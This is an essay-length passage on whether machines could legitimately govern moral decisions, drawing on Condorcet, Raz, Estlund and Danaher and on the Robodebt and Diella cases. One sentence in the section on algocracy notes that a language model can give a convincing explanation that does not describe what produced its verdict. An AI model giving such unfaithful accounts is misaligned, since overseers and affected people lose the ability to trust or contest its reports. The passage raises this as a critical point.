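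Some engineers acknowledge the problem. Jun Kyung You's student essay *Moral Artifacts* quotes a 2018 paper in which Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues wrote that the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions is arguably the lack of a formal statement of the true ethical principles. They proposed a voting-based system that replaces the true principles with an approximation that society agrees on. Such a system requires choosing how to combine people's opinions, a choice the Habermas Machine's designers also faced.

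*The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, shows how hard it is to keep politics out of moral government by machines. Hibbard would give the machines the aim of promoting people's long-term satisfaction with their lives, starting with the least happy. But some people might be so unhappy that nothing could console them, and a machine trying to raise the level of happiness might cause their deaths. As a technical fix, Hibbard suggests continuing to count such people as maximally unhappy after they die. He then concedes that euthanasia and the distribution of wealth are political questions, and that a political process must ultimately settle what machines value. His reason is that the stakes are high, but they are also high for most questions that people would want to hand over to machines.

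Speed matters a lot when people care more about having a rule than about which rule they have. For example, drivers need to know which side of the road to use, but either side will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) says that problems such as violence and disorder call for a coordinated response, which is hard to organise without someone who can issue directives. In the first days of an epidemic, a mediocre rule that everyone follows may save more lives than a better one that arrives a month later. This is a good reason to let somebody decide quickly and to reopen the decision when there is more time.

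### A hundred and one judges

Whether a machine's verdicts would be as good as those of deliberating people depends partly on how people's errors combine. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. Suppose 101 judges vote on questions with two possible answers, one of them correct, and each judge is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least 51 judges are wrong on the same question. A machine that is right 90% of the time would be much more accurate than any single judge but less accurate than the majority.

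Judges who have read the same newspapers do not err independently. Suppose the evidence everyone has seen is misleading in a quarter of cases, and each judge is right 30% of the time in those cases and 70% of the time in the rest. Every judge is still right 60% of the time overall, since 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.6. But the majority is now almost always wrong in the misleading cases and almost always right in the others, so it is right about 75% of the time. Adding another thousand judges would not help, and the machine that is right 90% of the time would now be more accurate than the majority.

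Estlund thinks Condorcet's result faces fatal obstacles when applied to democracy, and he bases his own defence of democracy on discussion. Discussion complicates the calculation further, because it can make people's errors more alike but can also expose misleading evidence.

Copies of a single model are the extreme case of shared error. If a government runs 101 copies of a model that is right 60% of the time, and they all make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also right 60% of the time.

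Suppose a country uses one system to decide one case for each of its million people. Cases come in ten equally common types, and the system gets nine types right and always misjudges the tenth. It will wrong 100,000 people, all in the same way. Officials who each made mistakes at random in one case out of ten would also wrong about 100,000 people. But if all of those people appealed to a second official, about 90,000 would get the right answer, whereas running the system again would correct none of its mistakes.

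The difference grows when people face one decision after another. Suppose that everyone faces five decisions and their cases always belong to the same type:

| | Officials' random errors | One system's shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | About 500,000 | 500,000 |
| People wronged at least once | About 410,000 | 100,000 |
| People wronged all five times | About 10 | 100,000 |

The system and the officials make equally many mistakes, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either. The system wrongs fewer people, but the same people bear every mistake. The choice between them depends on whether it is worse to wrong more people or to make the same people bear every mistake.

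A defender of the machine can reasonably reply that a uniform error is easier to find and correct. An auditor who tests the machine on 20 cases of the tenth type will find all 20 verdicts wrong, and a single repair will then fix the verdicts for all 100,000 people. Retraining thousands of officials takes years, and some will carry on as before.

The formula that understated black patients' kidney disease is an example. Because laboratories had applied the same adjustment to everyone, hospitals could use their records to work out when each patient should have joined the waiting list. By March 2024, according to the Associated Press, more than 14,000 black patients had received credit for lost time, averaging about two years.

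That correction required several things that a machine does not provide. Critics had to argue for years that the adjustment was unjust before the transplant network banned it. Hospitals had to keep the old test results and know which patients were black, or nobody could have found the people affected. The network needed the power to change past decisions as well as future ones.

A moral error is harder to find than a wrong laboratory value. The auditor can mark the machine's 20 verdicts wrong only if she has some other basis for judging the cases. If the machine's verdict has officially settled whether older patients may be passed over, an older patient who complains will seem not to have understood it. So the reply works only if people are free to keep disputing the verdicts, which automated moral governance was supposed to make unnecessary.

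### Authority as a service

The best support for premise 4 comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. He calls his answer the service conception. Roughly, an authority is legitimate if people better follow the reasons they already have by obeying its directives than by trying to work out for themselves what those reasons require. The matter must also be one where acting rightly is more important than deciding for oneself.

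A nurse might make mistakes in 5 of every 100 doses she calculates, while a program makes mistakes in 1. She already has a reason to give her patients the right dose, and the program helps her act on it. If she uses her own figure whenever the two differ, she is back to 5 mistakes. Unless she can tell when the program has gone wrong, she does best to follow its figure instead of weighing it against hers. This is why Raz says a legitimate directive pre-empts a person's own reasons, replacing them instead of being added to them.

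If a machine were equally reliable about moral questions, Raz's view would seem to give it authority because it would help people do what they already ought to do. That authority wouldn't depend on their votes, just as the program's authority doesn't depend on the nurse's vote.

But the service must help the person who obeys. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, accepts that some people know better than others what should be done in politics, and that following an expert can help someone meet her moral obligations. He argues that this justifies the expert's authority only if she can identify the expert reliably enough. The expert doesn't help her if finding the right one is as hard as answering the question herself.

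Suppose that a citizen gets 70% of moral questions right by herself. Two companies each offer her a machine. One is right 90% of the time and the other 50%. If she picks the better machine with probability q, she can expect to be right with probability

0.9q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.4q

This exceeds 0.7 only if q exceeds a half. If she can't tell the machines apart, she gains nothing by obeying one, even though one of them is far more reliable than she is.

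The nurse can check her program against what happens to patients, but a citizen has no such record for moral verdicts on disputed questions. She could test both machines on questions whose answers she knows, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun. That would rule out some bad machines, but two machines with opposite views about the duty to give to famine relief might both pass. Viehoff concludes that in a society with many moral outlooks, citizens either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reasons to obey different ones. Catholics and utilitarians, for example, might each find a machine that helps them, but that would not give either machine authority over the whole country.

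Raz's view also makes authority depend on the person and the decision. The dosing program has no authority over a pharmacologist who makes fewer mistakes than it does. Some decisions, such as whom to marry, matter partly because people make them for themselves, so a machine would have no authority over them even if it chose better. A government claims much broader authority, since its laws are supposed to bind everyone, including people who would do no worse without them.

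Some philosophers think the service conception leaves out something that binds rulers to the people they rule, such as consent or membership of the same community. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the conception can't explain the authority of democratic decisions, because that authority doesn't come entirely from the quality of the results. An advocate of machine rule could reply that democratic decisions have less authority than we suppose, but would still have to identify the right machine.

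### Knowing best and being in charge

An old argument for rule by experts resembles the argument for rule by machines. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) describes it as three claims: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule. Many democrats deny the first or second claim. Estlund allows that both may be true but objects, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the step from knowing to ruling the expert/boss fallacy.

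Estlund compares political authority with a doctor's. A surgeon may know better than her patient whether he needs an operation, but her right to operate comes mainly from his consent. Most people never consented to their government, so its authority must have some other source. Estlund thinks it must rest on a justification that people with any reasonable point of view could accept. He doesn't count everyone's objections, because a racist's refusal to accept that people are equal carries no moral weight. But an atheist may reasonably doubt that the pope knows God's will. Even if the pope does know it, Estlund says, that wouldn't permit anyone to force the atheist to live by Catholic doctrine.

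The objection to premise 4 is clear if we replace the pope with a machine. Suppose the machine correctly concludes that Singer's principle requires people to give up a third of their income. A critic who has read its reasons carefully may still reasonably doubt both the conclusion and the machine's reliability. The government then can't justify taking her money by telling her that the machine's judgment is better than hers.

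Estlund still thinks good judgement matters, and he takes the jury as his model. A jailer who is privately sure that a prisoner is innocent is not entitled to free him, because a properly conducted trial has moral force even when the verdict is mistaken. It would have no such force if juries decided at random. So a procedure needs some tendency to reach correct answers, but it doesn't have to be the most accurate one. Estlund claims that democracy does better than chance, and better than any other procedure that all reasonable points of view could accept.

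In 2006 Estlund debated this in Cato Unbound with the economist Bryan Caplan, who wanted economists to have more power over policy. Estlund wrote in *On Bosses* that his question about what makes someone boss was not rhetorical, since some bosses can answer it. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best" seems a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also thought Estlund's test came close to assuming what it was meant to prove.

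Caplan has a point, because many reasonable people doubt that majorities decide well, and critics whom Viehoff cites question whether anyone can separate reasonable from unreasonable views in a principled way. If reasonable doubt were enough to defeat any claim to rule, it might defeat democracy's claim as well as the machine's. But people who lose a vote must accept that their opponents' votes count as much as their own, whereas people overruled by the machine must accept that it has better moral judgement than they do on the question in dispute.

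Caplan's blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports a different reply from the philosopher Jason Brennan. Brennan agrees that expertise alone doesn't entitle anyone to power over others. But he argues that ignorant and irrational voters shouldn't have such power either, so restricting the vote to competent people would be less unjust than letting everyone vote. If a machine showed that most of us are incompetent at moral questions, Brennan's argument would count against our ruling one another, but it wouldn't give the machine a claim to rule. We might instead educate voters or leave more questions to each person's conscience.

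Estlund's objection therefore doesn't exclude machines permanently. A machine could gain expertise that all reasonable people accept, as they already accept that of calculators in arithmetic. Such agreement is hardest to imagine on questions where reasonable people disagree about what counts as a good answer.

### Verdicts that nobody can follow

Danaher uses Estlund's argument as the model for his own. He calls a system of government an algocracy if computer algorithms structure and constrain how people take part in it. He doesn't mean a machine that has seized power, and he doesn't use the word as an insult. His argument has two premises:

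1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces people's ability to do both.

He concludes that such reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions. People may adopt each system for a good reason, because it gives better results, and only later find that they can't follow what it does.

Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses. A traditional warehouse keeps books with books and furniture with furniture, so workers can find their way around. Amazon's program puts each item wherever there is space. This wastes less and works faster, but the workers need the program to find anything. They know what the system is for but can't follow what it does. Danaher thinks that isn't enough when a government coerces people. Those people must be able to examine and challenge the factors that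 decide their cases, though they don't need to understand every line of the code.

He gives three reasons why this is difficult. Companies and governments keep their systems secret, it's often unclear why programs that learn from data produced a result, and each program interacts with many others. Having a person review the decisions may not help. If the system is too complicated, she can't review it properly. If only specialists can understand it, everyone else has to trust them, so rule by machines becomes rule by experts.

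LLMs haven't removed the problem Danaher wrote about in 2016, even though they explain their verdicts in plain language to anyone who asks. A model can write a convincing explanation that doesn't describe what produced its verdict. A citizen could have her own model examine the government's, but Danaher considered a similar remedy and objected that most people would have to rely on someone else to build their assistant. Even an accurate explanation would only help a patient understand why a machine put her last, and she would still have had no part in deciding how it ranks people.

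Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks Danaher's argument is too simple. He argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of people's rights and of the obligations owed to them. Algorithms don't seem to be bound by such obligations in the relevant sense, so Volkov concludes that critics need a different explanation of what is wrong with rule by algorithm. A fairly simple one is that the ministers who install a program owe people an explanation even if the program can't, and they break that obligation if they enforce verdicts they can't explain.

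Danaher thinks dismantling these systems would sacrifice real benefits, possibly including fairer treatment, so he doesn't call for it. He also doubts that any of the compromises he examines would work alone. His worry applies much more to a model with billions of parameters than to the ten-variable kidney formula, which patients' groups could read and argue about.

### Robodebt

Australia has tested part of this argument on a large scale. In 2016 its government expanded the automation of a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed welfare overpayments. The new system sent about 20,000 letters a week, whereas staff had previously checked about 20,000 suspicious cases a year.

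Welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income for longer periods, often a whole year. The system divided this income evenly among the fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits. The system divided A$26,000 by 26 and assigned her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no job. People in her position then had to prove that they hadn't been overpaid, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

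The method worked for people with steady wages and failed for people whose income varied. In a 2021 judgment approving a settlement, the Federal Court put the unlawful debts claimed from about 433,000 people at A$1.76 billion. A Royal Commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In its July 2023 report, it called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation.

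The error was the same throughout, and people found it quickly. Lawyers in one government department had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. Early in 2017 a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal against such rulings, which would have brought the question before a more public court, and kept using the method on other people. It gave up the method only in November 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court. A single decision could have stopped the error, which affected hundreds of thousands of people, but nobody with the power to make that decision did so for more than two and a half years after the first ruling.

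It is fair to blame the officials for Robodebt's mistake, since people chose the method and the system only did a simple division, with no general moral reasoning. Automation also contributed, because it let the officials repeat the mistake on a scale that their staff could not have managed by hand, and it removed the stage at which someone might have telephoned an employer and found out the truth. The scheme was very efficient at issuing debt notices but much worse at finding out who owed money.

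### Diella

Albania's government presented a machine as a cure for officials' self-interest. In January 2025 it launched Diella, a virtual assistant that helped people obtain documents from a government website. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella would join his cabinet as a minister responsible for awarding government contracts. He promised it would make tenders completely free of corruption. Reuters noted that the government had not said what human oversight Diella would have, or how it would stop people from manipulating the system.

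Diella had less legal power than its title suggested. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a person remained answerable for it. Opposition members protested when Diella addressed parliament by video that month, and some called the appointment unconstitutional. In October Rama announced 83 more AI assistants, which he jokingly called Diella's children, one for each member of parliament from his party.

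In December 2025 the director and deputy director of the state agency that had developed Diella were placed under house arrest. Anti-corruption prosecutors suspected them of rigging the agency's tenders. Neither had been convicted, and the accusations concerned the officials' conduct, not any decision by Diella.

Even so, the case exposes a gap in the argument for an incorruptible judge. Diella can't take a bribe, but people have to write the requirements for a contract, enter the bids and maintain the software. A contractor who used to bribe the official who chose the winner can bribe one of those people instead. If the requirements include owning a machine that only one company owns, a program that applies them correctly will pick that company every time.

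Like Robodebt, Diella was not a general moral reasoner. It answered questions about documents and was meant to assess bids, so we can infer little from its record about how well a future machine might judge moral questions. But its record does show that giving a decision to a machine leaves people in charge of the machine, with the same motives as before.

### What people can hand over

Governments can still use machines for some tasks that machines do faster. When a kidney becomes available in the United States, a computer ranks the patients on the waiting list using a formula that people adopted. This speed saves lives because a donated kidney doesn't keep for long. A doctor can turn down an offer for a patient, and the transplant network can change the formula.

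Viehoff distinguishes two claims in a way that explains why this is acceptable. The first is that people must obey an expert because she is an expert. The second is that expertise is a good reason for choosing who fills a position that already has authority for independent reasons. He rejects the first claim for politics, and thinks its failure undermines the best argument that experts have a right to such positions. But voters and the designers of institutions may still take expertise into account. A legislature can likewise use a program because it is reliable. Citizens then have a duty to comply because of the legislature's authority, and if the legislature switches to another program, the old one's rankings will no longer bind anyone.

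Efficiency can therefore justify delegating a narrow task, under rules that people have set and can change, as long as anyone affected can appeal to a person with the power to overrule the machine. Danaher describes a proposal by the researchers Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz for such appeals. Under their proposal, people should learn that a system has made a decision about them, see the evidence and logic behind it, and be able to take their case to an impartial judge. Robodebt's victims received a letter, but many could not tell how the system had calculated the debt.

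Appeals cost money, but usually not enough to cancel the savings from using machines. Suppose an official costs £100 per case and a machine £1. Deciding a million cases would cost £100 million with officials. If the machine decides them all and one person in ten appeals to an official, the total is £1 million plus £10 million, which still saves 89%. Abolishing appeals would save another 10% of the original cost, but it would remove the main protection against shared errors.

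Keeping the arrangement revocable is harder. Amazon could not easily go back to shelving its books together, because its workers can't find anything without the program. Similarly, a government may keep the legal right to switch a system off but lose the staff who knew how to do the work. It would have to keep paying some people to decide cases without the machine, both to check its verdicts and to be able to take over, although a government that considered only cost would cut these jobs first.

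Talat and colleagues go further, calling a model that issues moral judgements "unsafe at any accuracy" because it shuts down debate and nobody can hold it responsible. That seems right about a machine whose verdicts are final, but it is too strong for a program that applies a published formula, because patients can hold the transplant network responsible and keep debating the formula.

Efficiency is no reason to let a machine decide what the formula should aim at, whose interests it should count, or when people must stop arguing about it. In the assisted dying case, a machine could check in seconds whether a patient's application meets every condition in the law, and a doctor could review the refusals. But if a machine decided whether the law should allow assisted dying at all, a patient could still ask why that decision should bind her, even if it saved parliament months of debate.
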